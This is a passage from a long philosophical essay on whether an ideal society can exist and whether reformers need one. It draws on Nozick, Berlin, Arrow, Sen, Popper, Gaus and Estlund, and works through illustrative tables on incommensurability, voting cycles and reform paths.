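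*What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* goes further and argues that any utopia we design today would look abhorrent to our more enlightened descendants, because every past generation was confident in its own utopia and turned out to be wrong. This gives us good reason to distrust our favourite designs. But the paper assumes that our descendants will be more enlightened and not just different. The last residents of the treeless town would also find their ancestors' ideals peculiar, and that wouldn't show they were more enlightened.

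### When readers are right to recoil

Some reactions contain information a designer should want. A reader who winces at the taboo on personal thanks in *Walden Two* may have noticed that gratitude gives friendships something extra leisure cannot replace. Skinner could answer her by showing that members of the community have another way to express gratitude. Telling her that medieval people would have winced at the internet would do little to address her objection.

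It helps to ask people exactly what they would miss. Suppose a reader sympathises with the Savage in *Brave New World*, who wants both poetry and typhoid. She could imagine a world with the poetry but without the typhoid. If she is content with it, she never wanted the disease itself. If she still feels uneasy, perhaps she thinks that great poetry needs real danger. That is a claim about how people write, and it may or may not be true.

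The history of disappointment with proposed ideal societies is also some evidence that none exists. Writers with very different politics have proposed them for centuries, and readers have had different complaints about each. We would expect this if every society had to give up something important, but also if readers always found something to complain about. We cannot tell from ratings alone which explanation is right.

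### How to tell bias from insight

A researcher could describe an ordinary present-day town in the style of a utopia, including its timetable and its rules about children, sewage and queuing, and disguise it enough that readers don't recognise it. Suppose people who are happy living there rate the description 3.2 out of 5. A utopia that scores 3.8 would then have done rather well, and it would have fallen short of 4 mostly because people were rating a description rather than the experience of living there.

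The researcher could also present the same society in different ways. One group reads a summary, another reads a resident's diary, and a third reads the summary with a note that the place exists and has a waiting list. If the scores differ widely, readers are responding to the presentation. If people in all three groups object to the same rule, the rule itself is probably the cause.

Living in a society would be a better test of it than reading about it. Barnett's *Will Earth be a utopia for humans* defines utopia for a prediction market, a site where people bet on future events, and whoever settles the bets has to use their own judgement in applying the definition. People who had spent a year in the future world would be better placed to judge. A year is long enough to get past the initial strangeness and find out whether the residents are as happy as they look. But visitors who leave after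 a year don't grow old or raise children there, and someone who stays for twenty years may come to like the place simply because it is home.

Moving people in both directions would help with that last problem. For example, if one society raises children communally and another raises them in private families, some people who grew up in each could spend ten years in the other and then all say which they prefer.

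| People raised communally prefer | People raised in families prefer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Communal life | Communal life | Communal life suits both groups better |
| Family life | Family life | Family life suits both groups better |
| Family life | Communal life | People adapt to where they live now, or enjoy the change |
| Communal life | Family life | People stay attached to how they grew up |

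Only the first two results would be evidence that one society is better. The other two would fit with either society being better, or with neither being better. In practice, answers would also vary within each group, since some people raised in families long to leave them.

The test doesn't account for manipulation of the kind Huxley described. If the communal society gives everyone a drug that makes them love it, both groups will prefer it, and the table will show it as the clear winner. To rule this out, researchers would have to look at how people came to change their minds. Someone who learned to love chess by playing it can find out exactly how that happened and still love it, but someone who discovers that counsellors changed her tastes while she slept has a reason to doubt those tastes, however much she enjoys her life.

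Even with all these precautions, researchers could test only the societies that somebody had described or built. If every one of them failed for good reasons, someone might still devise a better one. Ruling that out would require an argument about people, or about what is good for them, that applies to every possible society.

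## Could one kind of society be best for everyone?

Robert Nozick thought people differ too much for one society to suit them all. Isaiah Berlin thought some of the things that are good for people cannot exist together in any society. If either is right, no single society is best for everyone, however well someone describes it.

### Different lives, different communities

In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick distinguishes four theses about which lives and communities are objectively best for people, whatever they want.

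| Thesis | Best lives | Best community |
|---|---|---|
| Ia | The same kind of life is best for everyone | One kind can serve everyone |
| Ib1 | Different lives are best for different people | One kind is still best for all of them |
| Ib2 | Different lives are best for different people | No one kind is best for all of them |
| II | For each person, many very different lives tie as best | No one kind is best for every selection from those lives |

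One kind of society could be best for everyone if the same kind of life is best for everyone (Ia), or if people's best lives differ but one kind of society suits them all (Ib1). A surgeon and a cellist, for example, have different best lives but can lead them in the same city. No single kind of society is best for everyone if people's best lives require different kinds of society (Ib2), or if many very different lives tie as best for each person and no one society is best for them all (II). Under Ib2, one person might live best where neighbours share everything they own, and another where nobody else has a claim on her earnings, so no single set of property laws gives both of them what they need.

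Thesis II depends on its second half. If Clara could live equally well as a fisher or a nun, a harbour town with a convent would suit her either way, so a tie between lives does not by itself rule out one best community. If fishing were among the best lives for everybody, nobody would have a reason to leave a fishing village, even though it would not be better than every alternative.

To make it plausible that no one kind of community is objectively best for everyone, Nozick lists about three dozen people, including Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, the baseball player Yogi Berra, the anarchist Emma Goldman, the novelist Ayn Rand, Buddha, Moses, Hugh Hefner, Frank Sinatra and finally "you, and your parents". He asks readers to imagine all of these people living in any utopia the readers have seen described in detail. He also asks whether the best society for all of them would be rural or urban,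 luxurious or austere, and whether people there would marry, own property, pray or face danger.

The list is very persuasive against Ia, but less so against Ib1. In the 1950s, four of the people on it (Berra, Rand, the novelist Norman Mailer and the Lubavitcher Rebbe) lived or worked in and around New York. A big enough city can hold a ballpark, a publisher and a Hasidic court, but it can't have two sets of basic laws. Goldman wanted to abolish private property and Rand wanted to protect it from nearly all taxation, so any city would have disappointed at least one of them. Their disagreement still doesn't quite establish Ib2, which concerns what is best for people rather than what they want, because Rand might have flourished under laws she hated.

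Nozick also points out that no utopian author makes everyone live exactly the same life, and asks whether the reasons for this also count against having only one kind of community. They do to some extent, but a school can teach the violin to one child and chemistry to another under the same timetable. We therefore need some reason to think that people also differ in the rules they should live under.

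A utopian might answer that these people differ so much only because worse societies formed them. Nozick thinks this is why utopian writers pay so much attention to moulding the young. He allows for some change but insists that utopia is where our grandchildren are to live, and that we should still recognise them as family. Without such a limit, designers could easily make one society best for all its members by producing members to fit it, as Huxley's do in *Brave New World*, but this would not make it best for anyone alive now.

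### Berlin's wolves and lambs

Even someone choosing only for herself may be unable to have everything she thinks good. Berlin developed this point in "The Pursuit of the Ideal", a Turin address printed in The New York Review of Books in 1988. He traced it to Machiavelli, who wanted to restore something like the Roman republic, with bold, proud and resourceful citizens. Machiavelli did not condemn the Christian virtues of humility and patience under suffering, but he observed that people who lived by them would be trampled on in such a state, and he left his readers to choose between the two ways of life.

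Berlin found similar conflicts elsewhere. Liberty and equality are both goods, but they conflict because "total liberty for wolves is death to the lambs". Spontaneity is a marvellous quality, but very spontaneous people are poor at the careful planning on which a society's welfare may depend. Strict justice can require punishing someone whom mercy would forgive.

The last example best shows why Berlin thought the problem was one of logic. A judge can show a thief mercy only by giving him less than the full sentence he deserves. More wealth or better technology would not remove this conflict, because part of what we mean by mercy is going easier on people than strict justice would. Berlin replies that anyone who promises a world in which justice and mercy never conflict must be using the words in some other sense. He therefore calls the idea of a perfect whole, in which all good things coexist,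 "conceptually incoherent" and not merely unattainable.

This seems right about perfection, except that some conflicts can disappear when nothing gives rise to them. In a society without crime, judges would never have to choose between justice and mercy. They would also have no chance to be merciful, but that is hardly a loss, just as a town without fires loses nothing when its firefighters have no chance to be brave. The conflict between liberty and equality is harder to remove, since it arises wherever people differ in strength or talent and are free to use it.

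A society could be the best without being perfect. No suitcase is both the roomiest and the lightest, yet one may be the best for a week in Rome. The best society might have a great deal of liberty and a fair amount of equality, but less of each than a society devoted to that value alone. To rule this out, Berlin must also claim that there is no correct rate at which to trade one value for another. He believes something close to this. He says there is no clear answer to how much of one good we should sacrifice for another, and that we can set priorities but never final ones.

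Berlin rejects relativism, which he describes as treating moral differences like a preference for coffee over champagne. He thinks there are many objective values, though not infinitely many, and that people can understand those of distant cultures well enough to see how someone could live by them. He also thinks that people in very different societies largely agree about right and wrong, and that there can be no compromise over slavery or ritual murder. On his view, a great many societies are therefore clearly worse than others, and his pluralism casts doubt only on comparisons between the better ones.

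Berlin also makes the practical objection that every solution creates new problems. When children grow up with the freedom and comfort their parents longed for, they forget the old ills and want something else. If so, a society could be best for one generation but not the next. An ideal might allow for this by including good ways to change its rules, but it would then have to leave many of those rules open.

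### When neither society is better

Two goods are incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they are not exactly equal either. This cannot happen with height, since two people are the same height if neither is taller. The usual argument that it can happen with goods is the small-improvement argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates with an example from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Someone could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither career seems better. If they were exactly equal, a small pay rise at the law firm would make the legal career better. It does not seem to, which suggests that the two careers are not equal.

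The same argument applies to the families choosing rules for their island:

1. Common land is neither better nor worse than private plots.
2. Common land with a good well is better than common land without one.
3. Common land with a good well is still not better than private plots.

If common land and private plots were exactly equal, anything better than one would also be better than the other, which would make the third step false. So if all three steps are true, the two arrangements are not equal, and since neither is better, they are incommensurable.

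One possible explanation is that good reasons limit how much weight each value should get without fixing it exactly. Suppose security should count for somewhere between 40 and 60 per cent, and independence for the rest. Then one society is better than another only if it scores higher on every weighting in that range.

| Society | Security | Independence | Score if security counts for 40% | Score if security counts for 60% |
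|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common land | 7 | 4 | 5.2 | 5.8 |
| Common land with a well | 7.5 | 4 | 5.4 | 6.1 |
| Private plots | 4 | 7 | 5.8 | 5.2 |
| Feudal estate | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The feudal estate is worse than all the others, and common land is better with the well than without it. Private plots are better than common land with a well if security counts for 40 per cent, but worse if it counts for 60. Nothing in the table beats either of these two at both weights, but neither is the best society, because the best would have to be at least as good as every other. If they were exactly tied, both would be best. The economist Amartya Sen has argued that a choice can be justified as long as no alternative is better. By that standard, the families may pick either of the two, but not the estate.

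One society can be best even if some of the others are incommensurable with each other. If the well and some other improvements raised the security of common land to 9, common land would score at least 6.0 on every weighting and beat private plots outright. A new design, such as shared pasture with private gardens, could also beat both. If it scored 6.5 for both security and independence, it would be the best of the five. Pluralists therefore have to claim not only that some pairs of societies are incommensurable, but also that nobody can improve on all the good designs at once, because beyond some point more security always means less independence.

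The small-improvement argument is also open to doubt. Perhaps one of Raz's careers is better and we don't know which. Or perhaps "better" is vague, as "bald" is. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not, and counting their hairs wouldn't settle the matter. In *The small improvement argument* (2008), Espinoza holds that the argument cannot distinguish incomparability from this sort of vagueness. The philosopher Ruth Chang accepts that neither career is better and that they are not equal, but thinks they are still comparable because they are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

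These explanations have different implications for an ideal society. If we are merely ignorant, one society may be best and more study could reveal it. If "better" is vague, there may be no fact about which of several good societies is best. On Chang's view, there can be several societies that no other surpasses. Ignorance is a fairly good explanation when people compare ways of life that nobody has tried, but it is less convincing when someone has spent twenty happy years under each arrangement and still can't rank them.

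A series of choices between incommensurable societies can leave people worse off. The families could give up common land with a well for private plots, since neither is better, and years later give up the plots for common land without a well, for the same reason. They would then be back on common land, but without the well. They can avoid this by remembering what they gave up and counting it in the next choice.

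### Three people and three votes

If good reasons don't fix the weights, voting can fail to settle them too, as the French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785. Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo have to live together in a commune, a market town or a monastery.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Commune | Town | Monastery |
| Ben | Town | Monastery | Commune |
| Cleo | Monastery | Commune | Town |

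Ada and Cleo prefer the commune to the town. Ada and Ben prefer the town to the monastery. But Ben and Cleo prefer the monastery to the commune. Whichever society they choose, two of the three would rather live in one of the others.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this difficulty is not peculiar to majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives five conditions for a rule that turns people's rankings into a ranking for the group:

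- The rule works whatever rankings people have.
- It always produces a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- No one person's preferences always prevail.
- The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.

With three or more options and a finite group of at least two people, no rule meets all five conditions. Majority voting fails the second. A points system that gives three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third always produces a ranking (here a three-way tie), but it fails the last condition. If Ada moves the monastery above the town in her ranking, the town loses a point and drops behind the commune, even though nobody has changed their mind about whether the town or the commune is better.

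So no rule that is fair in this sense can always turn people's rankings alone into one social ranking. One society could still be objectively best. Three doctors' rankings of three treatments could together form a cycle, and one treatment might still be the most likely to save the patient. The theorem is a problem only for the view that the best society is whatever a fair rule would select from people's rankings.

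People's preferences don't always produce a cycle, either. Suppose the designs lie along one line, and Ruth, Omar and Ilse each like a design less the further it is from their favourite. If Omar's favourite lies between the other two, it gets at least two of the three votes against any other design.

Someone might also use Arrow's theorem against an ideal society by replacing the voters with values. The commune, the town and the monastery rank in one order for liberty, another for equality and a third for security, so perhaps no rule can combine the three rankings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reply by the philosopher Susan Hurley. A voting rule has to work for any rankings voters might have, because voters can change their minds. But each value allows only one ranking of a given set of options, so a rule for weighing values doesn't need to meet Arrow's first condition.

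### Comparing one person's gain with another's loss

A ranking shows that Ada prefers the commune to the town, but not whether she would be heartbroken or mildly annoyed to lose it. Arrow left out such information because he thought comparing wellbeing between people was meaningless. *The Possibility of Social Choice* (Sen, 1999) recounts that economists had adopted this view in the 1930s under the influence of Lionel Robbins, who wrote that "Every mind is inscrutable to every other mind".

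This is a severe restriction. Suppose a government could take a little money from a millionaire and give it to a hungry person, or do the reverse. In both cases the person who gains is in favour and the person who pays is against, so rankings alone don't distinguish the two transfers. According to the Nobel Prize's *Press release* on Sen's award, leaving out comparisons of wellbeing also precluded "saying anything worthwhile about inequality". Sen replied to Arrow that rankings may be enough for a voting method but not for judging how good societies are, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*.

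Suppose we can compare wellbeing and score how well each person would live in each society.

| | Ada | Ben | Cleo | Total | Worst-off person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commune | 10 | 4 | 6 | 20 | 4 |
| Town | 9 | 10 | 3 | 22 | 3 |
| Monastery | 5 | 6 | 10 | 21 | 5 |

These scores fit the rankings that produced the cycle, but adding them up removes the cycle, and the town has the highest total. This works only if the scores are comparable between people. If Cleo's scale were arbitrary, we could double all her numbers without changing anything about her, and the monastery would win with 31.

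Even if the scores can be compared, that doesn't settle which society is best. The monastery is better for whoever is worst off, so the choice depends on whether we care more about the total or about the people with least. Even if the town is best overall, Cleo would do better in either of the other societies. The top-ranked society can still be a poor place for some of its members to live.

Grading offers another way around Arrow's theorem, without measuring wellbeing. Voters can grade each society as excellent, good, acceptable or poor, and the group can rank societies by their middle grade. This meets versions of all Arrow's conditions, and late in life Arrow accepted that grading opened possibilities his framework had ruled out. But voters need to mean much the same thing by each grade. If Ada calls everything excellent and Cleo never does, we learn little more from their grades than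 from their rankings.

### The case for one basic value

Believers in a single ideal can reject Berlin's picture. A hedonist, for example, thinks pleasure is the only thing good in itself and suffering the only thing bad in itself. For her, liberty and equality matter only because of how they make people feel, so the conflict between wolves and lambs becomes a practical question about which laws give them the greatest total happiness, net of suffering. No two societies are incommensurable, because each has a total, and either the totals are equal or one is higher. In any finite list of feasible societies, at least one must therefore have the highest total.

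This is the best argument for the existence of an ideal society. It also explains why people disagree so much about liberty and equality, since the effects of laws on happiness are hard to predict. Nobody has to work out how to trade off values that have nothing in common.

The theory has some unattractive results, though. Jeremy Bentham, who pioneered it, was concerned with total happiness rather than who gets it. Sen points out that the utilitarian ideal would therefore give less income to someone whose disability already reduces the enjoyment they get from income. Nozick describes a machine that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. Many people would refuse to spend their lives in it, and pluralists take this to show that people value more than pleasure. Hedonists can answer that people distrust the machine or are attached to the lives they already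 have. But the refusal fits Hornsey and colleagues' finding that few people want unbroken happiness.

Believing in one basic value doesn't guarantee a complete ranking either. John Stuart Mill thought that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity. If there is no exact rate of exchange between the pleasures of poetry and sunbathing, hedonists face incommensurability too. On the other hand, a pluralist who thought that security should count for exactly 53 per cent and independence for 47 could rank every society on the island. A complete ranking requires exact trade-offs between different values or different kinds of pleasure. Pluralists find it hard to believe that such trade-offs exist, and hedonists don't need them only if all pleasures are of one kind.

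### Would reflection bring people together?

Perhaps people disagree about the ideal society mostly because they are ignorant, biased or confused. If everyone knew all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and understood what it was like to live each way of life, they might all favour the same society. Nozick notes that utopians tend to expect something similar, each thinking that good and rational people would freely choose the pattern he favours once they saw its merits.

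This hope has some support. Most people now condemn slavery, which many educated people once defended, and few who condemn it would change their minds after learning more about it. But this agreement, like the shared wish to end hunger and violence, is only about what a society should avoid.

Discussion can also make a group's preferences more orderly without making them the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that deliberation sometimes brings people closer to ranking options along a common line, as Ruth, Omar and Ilse do. That would help them vote, but Ruth and Ilse would still want very different worlds.

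Reflection might even make people disagree more. A monk and a trader who each think hard about their lives could both become surer that they chose well. Any agreement between them would count for much more if it came from understanding each other's reasons than if years in the same school had made them alike.

Even if everyone converged for good reasons, they might converge on Ib2. Thoreau and Sinatra could agree completely that Thoreau should live by a pond and Sinatra in a city with nightclubs. People can therefore agree about what is best for each person without agreeing that one kind of society is best for all of them.

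### Is "many communities" a single ideal too?

A defender of one ideal society can include all this variety in it. It would have ponds, nightclubs, communes and monasteries, and people would live wherever suited them. This looks like Ib1, in which one very varied society serves many kinds of life. It also looks a lot like Nozick's own proposal, a framework within which people form and leave communities with different rules.

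Nozick asked whether his view was utopian or anti-utopian, and took the difficulty of answering as a sign that it combined the virtues of both. He leaves daily life open but accepts that one thing should be fixed for everybody, that the framework is voluntary. His view therefore does contain a single ideal, but it concerns the rules between communities, while most utopias specify the rules within one. It also requires much less knowledge, because its designer does not have to decide whether people should own their land in common or live without meat.

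Nozick's framework is not an ideal for everyone. Nozick admits that some people want a bond that includes all of humanity and covers every part of life, with everyone working towards the same great goal. They may form a community and try to persuade others to join, but a community of a few thousand people would not give them a goal shared by all. Nozick replies that nobody has the right to impose such unity on the rest. That may be a good reason not to give these people what they want, but it doesn't show that the framework is best for them.

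Berlin's argument applies here too. A world of many communities has much liberty and variety, but it loses some unity and probably some equality, since a community of bankers will be richer than a community of poets. Someone who thinks these losses are worth it has made a trade-off on behalf of everybody. The framework also has to set some rules for all its communities, including whether parents may raise their children without ever telling them that other communities exist.

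## Is an ideal needed to choose among imperfect societies?

A government that can afford better pensions or better nurseries, but not both, has to choose between two flawed societies. Ministers can make that choice without first working out the ideal society, as Sen argued in *The Idea of Justice* (2009). He was responding mainly to the American philosopher John Rawls, who began *A Theory of Justice* (1971) with the principles of a perfectly just society. Rawls held that we need these principles before we can deal systematically with existing injustice.

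### Mountains and paintings

Sen argues that we can rank two societies without identifying a perfect one. An openDemocracy article on his work describes his analogy with mountains. We can find out whether Kilimanjaro is taller than Mount McKinley by measuring the two, and knowing that Everest is taller than both doesn't help.

Identifying a perfect society would not be enough to choose among imperfect ones either. Someone may think the *Mona Lisa* is the best picture in the world and still not know whether she prefers a particular Picasso to a particular Van Gogh. Wiens (2017) explains in *The Tyranny of a Metaphor* that societies can fall short of perfect justice in liberty, equality, welfare or security, and that we can't learn from a description of perfection how much each shortfall matters. We also can't simply pick whichever society most resembles the perfect one. In another of Sen's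 examples, a person who prefers red wine to white may like either better than a mixture, even though the mixture is more like red wine than white wine is.

Comparing mountains makes ranking societies look easier than it is, since everyone agrees how to measure height. But as Kamm notes in *Sen on Justice and Rights*, Sen accepts that some societies can't be ranked against each other, and wants people to remove the injustices they can recognise.

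A surveyor can compare two mountains without knowing about Everest, but needs a unit of length. Wiens reports that some of Sen's critics think reasoning about perfect justice helps us find an equivalent measure for comparing societies. If you object to an imaginary society in which nobody is poor but some people are a thousand times richer than others, you must have some reason to care about equality besides poverty. Imagining that society helps you work out what to measure, even though the society isn't perfect.

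*Amartya Sen's Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010) defends the stronger claim that theories for guiding action depend on an account of full justice. Such theories have to address, for example, whether one generation should make sacrifices so that later ones can live in a more just society. Answering that requires some idea of the later society, but it doesn't require knowing what the best possible society is, just as parents can save for a better house without knowing what the best possible house is.

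A ranking alone, however, is not enough for most decisions. Estlund (2016), in *Just and Juster*, imagines American Supreme Court judges using a loophole to accept lavish gifts from parties to their cases. A campaigner could try to close the loophole, which might fail, or work on a smaller cause that is sure to succeed. If closing the loophole would improve justice twice as much, a 50 per cent chance of closing it is as good as certain success with the other cause. But a ranking shows only which outcome is better, so "twice as much" has no meaning. The campaigner needs to know roughly how much better it is.

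Estlund grants that comparisons of this richer kind are enough for making choices. He still objects to theories that contain nothing else, because under them we can't meaningfully say that slavery is unjust, only that it is less just than something else. He also thinks that convictions like "slavery is unjust" help us work out the comparisons. That seems right, but people can know that slavery is unjust without knowing what a fully just society would do about inheritance.

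### One institution at a time

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper argued against starting from an ideal. He contrasted utopian engineers, who decide on a society's ideal form and rebuild the whole society to match, with piecemeal engineers, who look for the most urgent evils and tackle those. Piecemeal engineers change one institution at a time, such as unemployment insurance. They may have an ideal in mind, but their method doesn't depend on it.

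Popper was mainly concerned with how people learn from mistakes. If a country changes only its unemployment insurance, officials can compare the results with what they expected and reverse the change if necessary. If it changes its property laws, schools, courts and farms in the same year and the harvest then fails, nobody can easily tell which change was responsible. Rebuilding a whole society also gives a few people a great deal of power for a long time. They are likely to silence complaints, which are some of the best evidence that the plan is going wrong.

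Popper also thought that people agree more easily about evils than about ideals, which fits the results of Karnofsky's survey.

But small changes are not always reversible. In 1859 a landowner in Victoria released about two dozen rabbits for shooting, and Australia has never got rid of their descendants. Some large changes are easier to undo. The United States banned the sale of alcohol nationwide in 1920 and ended the ban in 1933. Popper's argument therefore supports changes whose effects people can observe and undo, and these are often, but not always, small.

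Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, later coined the word "protopia" for a society that gets slightly better every year. He expects new technology to create almost as many problems as benefits, so the yearly gain is hard to notice. But a gain of 1 per cent a year compounds to a 2.7-fold increase over a century. Protopia has no final form for a novelist to describe, so it can't repel readers as Walden Two does. However, it gives reformers little idea of which improvement to make next. William MacAskill, a philosopher who writes about the long-term future, has criticised piecemeal reform for its lack of direction.

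### Stuck at 55

A series of improvements can also lead away from the best society within reach, as the political philosopher A. John Simmons argued in 2010 in defence of Rawls. In his view, the purpose of thinking about existing injustice is to find a route to perfect justice. Reformers who don't know what perfect justice would look like may make changes that bring it no closer, or get stuck with a society that is better than similar ones but not the best they could reach.

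Suppose there are five possible designs for a society, and each differs from the next by one reform.

| Design | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 40 | 55 | 50 | 45 | 90 |

A society that starts at A and accepts only improvements moves to B and stops there, because C is worse. To reach E, it would have to accept two changes for the worse. Sweden faced a similar problem when it decided to drive on the right instead of the left. It switched all its traffic at once in 1967, because switching the lorries first would have been much worse than either system.

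Whether moving from B to E is worthwhile depends on how sure people are about E. Suppose each step takes a decade and they plan for twelve. If they stay at B, they collect 12 times 55, or 660 points. If they spend a decade each at C and D and the other ten at E, they collect 995. But E might score 20 instead of 90. If they could never leave it, they would then collect only 295 points, so moving is worthwhile only if they think E has more than a 52 per cent chance of scoring 90. If they could walk back to B after one bad decade at E, they would still collect 595 points, and a chance of just over 16 per cent would be enough. Popper valued being able to undo small reforms, and the same ability makes big reforms much safer too.

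In this calculation, points gained later fully offset points lost in the first two decades. The people living at C and D might disagree, especially if most of them will be dead before anyone reaches E.

The example supports Simmons's important point that a society can do badly by looking only one step ahead, but it does not show that anyone needs an ideal. The people at B need to know that E is much better than B. Whether some design Z would score 95 makes no difference to whether they should go to E.

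The sociologist Erik Olin Wright suggested that reformers could travel with a compass instead of a map, checking only that they are moving in the right direction. Holbo (2013), in *Utopianism, Conservatism, Ideal Theory*, objects that things may well have to get worse before they get better, and that the compass gives no guidance when they do. For example, if society B is more just than the societies on either side of it, a compass that points towards greater justice would point back to B from both sides. Holbo finds a more modest rule in Wright's work, that someone who wants a whole loaf should prefer a slice today with some chance of the loaf tomorrow to half a loaf with no chance of more. This is sensible if the chance is good enough, but someone who is hungry now may reasonably take the half.

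### When half an ideal is worse than none

C and D could be worse than B, even though they lie on the way to E, because institutions affect one another. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed how this can happen in their 1956 theory of the second best. An economy has to meet several conditions to be as efficient as possible. If it can't meet one of them, meeting more of the others may make things worse.

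A hypothetical town has only one cement works and no tax on pollution. Buyers would pay €200 for the first tonne of cement, and the price they will pay falls by €1 with each further tonne. Each tonne costs €40 to make and creates dust that does €60 of harm to the neighbours. In the ideal version of this market, several firms would compete and pay a tax of €60 per tonne to cover the harm.

The monopolist makes the most profit by selling 80 tonnes a month. Competing firms would lower the price to €40 and sell 160 tonnes, although every tonne after the hundredth does more harm than good. With the tax, competing firms would sell 100 tonnes, but a monopolist would sell only 50. The table shows what the cement is worth to its buyers each month, minus the cost of making it and the harm from the dust.

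| | No tax on dust | Tax on dust |
|---|---|---|
| One firm | €4,800 | €3,750 |
| Competing firms | €3,200 | €5,000 |

High prices and pollution are both bad, but the monopolist's high prices keep pollution down. The town is therefore worse off with only one of the ideal's two features than with neither, so ranking markets by how many of these features they have would put them in the wrong order.

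A council that followed Popper's method too literally would also go wrong here. It would try competition, find that this did harm, and reverse it, then do the same with the tax. Each test would be fair, but the council would never discover that the two reforms work well together. The loss would be small, because the town is only €200 a month short of the best result.

According to the theory, moving closer to an ideal can make things worse, but it doesn't always. If cement produced no dust, for example, competition would help at once. So a description of the ideal market can suggest reforms to consider, but the council still has to work out what each one would do in the town as it is.

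### Judging societies from a distance

In *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), the American philosopher Gerald Gaus based a general argument against using an ideal as a guide on this kind of interaction. He borrowed a model from the biologist Stuart Kauffman, in which an organism has N genes and the effect of each depends on K others. When K is zero, each gene contributes separately to fitness, and a species can reach the best combination by improving one gene at a time. As K rises, there are more combinations that no single change can improve, even though better ones exist. Gaus replaces genes with institutions and fitness with justice. He calls a landscape of possible societies "rugged" if it has many of these combinations, or peaks.

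Wiens works out when an ideal would help people find their way. If there is only one peak, they can reach it by always going uphill, as Sen recommends. If the landscape is as rugged as possible, changing one institution can raise or lower justice by any amount, and only a perfectly accurate map would help. Simmons is right only about the cases in between, where similar societies tend to be similarly just but there are several peaks.

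Gaus thinks we are probably in one of these intermediate cases, but that we can reliably predict only how societies close to our own would work. Gaus (2018) illustrates this with a country that has to organise public goods, private goods, incomes and jobs. It can leave each to the market, to officials or to a democratic vote, which gives 81 possible societies. At present officials provide public goods and the market handles the rest, and the country scores 50 for justice. Its ideal, which scores 100, leaves private goods to the market and puts everything else to a vote.

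One step towards this ideal is to let people vote on public goods. But the market still makes some people very rich, and they may use their money to control the vote, so justice falls to 40. Officials could instead take over the distribution of incomes. This raises justice to 60 but leads away from the ideal of self-government, because it puts experts in charge of much of the economy. The country must choose between a fairly certain gain nearby and a distant ideal that might not be as good as it looks. Gaus calls this "The Choice", and thinks people who pursue an ideal must often give up the nearby gain, because otherwise the ideal would give them little guidance.

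Nobody knows how most of the 81 societies would work, and Gaus asks why we should be more confident about the ideal than about the societies on the way to it. He expects people to change their minds about which society is ideal as they get closer to it. In an essay for the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, a writer who once used a stateless society as a guide for judging politics now thinks that such ideals rest on guesswork and are probably wrong.

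Some of the trouble in Gaus's example comes from how he measures a society's distance from the ideal. If we count the institutions that differ, the society in which officials set incomes is no further from the ideal than the present one, since each differs in three. Gaus accepts that someone who arranged the societies differently would not face the same choice.

A society can also be very different from ours and still be familiar. The Swedes had good evidence about driving on the right, because their neighbours already did it. If another country has voted on incomes for thirty years, we may learn more from its records than from a theory about a small change that nobody has tried. Gaus's doubts are strongest about societies unlike any that has existed, which include most utopias.

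Holbo (2016), in *More On Gaus' The Tyranny of the Ideal*, sums up the advice as climbing to the top of whatever mountain you are on, because you probably can't see the highest one. Gaus leaves some room for bolder searches. He compares reformers to a manufacturer who has most of her research teams make small improvements to a product but lets a few work on radical ideas. The teams improving Sony's Betamax video recorders could have perfected them without ever inventing the laser disc. Unlike a manufacturer, who can test a radical idea in a laboratory, a country that votes on incomes has to test it on its citizens.

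Wiens also questions whether people with an ideal have to pursue it. They might use it to see what they would give up by taking the nearby gain, and then take the gain anyway. But that requires a fairly clear view of the ideal, which Gaus thinks they lack.

### Ideals that nobody will meet

The American philosopher David Estlund thinks ideals could be true even if Gaus is right that they are poor guides to action. In *Precis of Utopophobia*, a summary of his book, Estlund (2020) argues that a theory of justice is not defective merely because no society is ever likely to live up to it.

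Estlund accepts the common objection that justice can't require the impossible, but points out that something can be very unlikely without being impossible. He could easily dance like a chicken during a lecture, but he never will. Similarly, a society may be able to share its wealth fairly but never do it.

A better objection is that people are too selfish by nature to meet some standards. Estlund replies with the example of Bill, who dumps his rubbish because he is too selfish to bring himself to take it to the kerb. Nobody would say that this excuses him. Estlund then adds Nina, Kim and eventually the whole human race, all with the same excuse. He argues that Bill's selfishness doesn't begin to excuse him just because everyone else is selfish too.

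This argument works well for rubbish, but less well for other things that people can't bring themselves to do. Parents could divide their time equally between their own children and strangers' children, but almost none would. Their unwillingness looks less like a failing than Bill's laziness does. Estlund could reply that we then need a moral argument that parents may favour their own children, since the fact that they always will isn't enough. If he is right, human nature doesn't refute an ideal by itself, though it may give us a reason to re-examine it.

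Estlund does not recommend that people act as if everyone would meet the ideal. In one of his examples, a patient will live if one doctor cuts and another stitches. Without an operation the patient will die painlessly, but if the first doctor cuts and nobody stitches, the patient will die in agony. Both doctors go golfing, and each would have gone whatever the other did. The first doctor would be wrong to cut, knowing that no one will stitch. Yet something still seems to have gone morally wrong, and we can explain this only by mentioning the operation that should have taken place. An unmet ideal can likewise help us explain what is wrong with a society, even when taking one step towards it would do harm.

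*A Little Bit Utopian?* (2013) quotes Estlund's further point that it is worth knowing whether a proposal is an approximation to justice or a concession to unfortunate facts. Both might lead to the same policy. For example, a country might keep prisons because justice requires them or because it has failed to prevent crime in better ways, and it has something to regret only in the second case.

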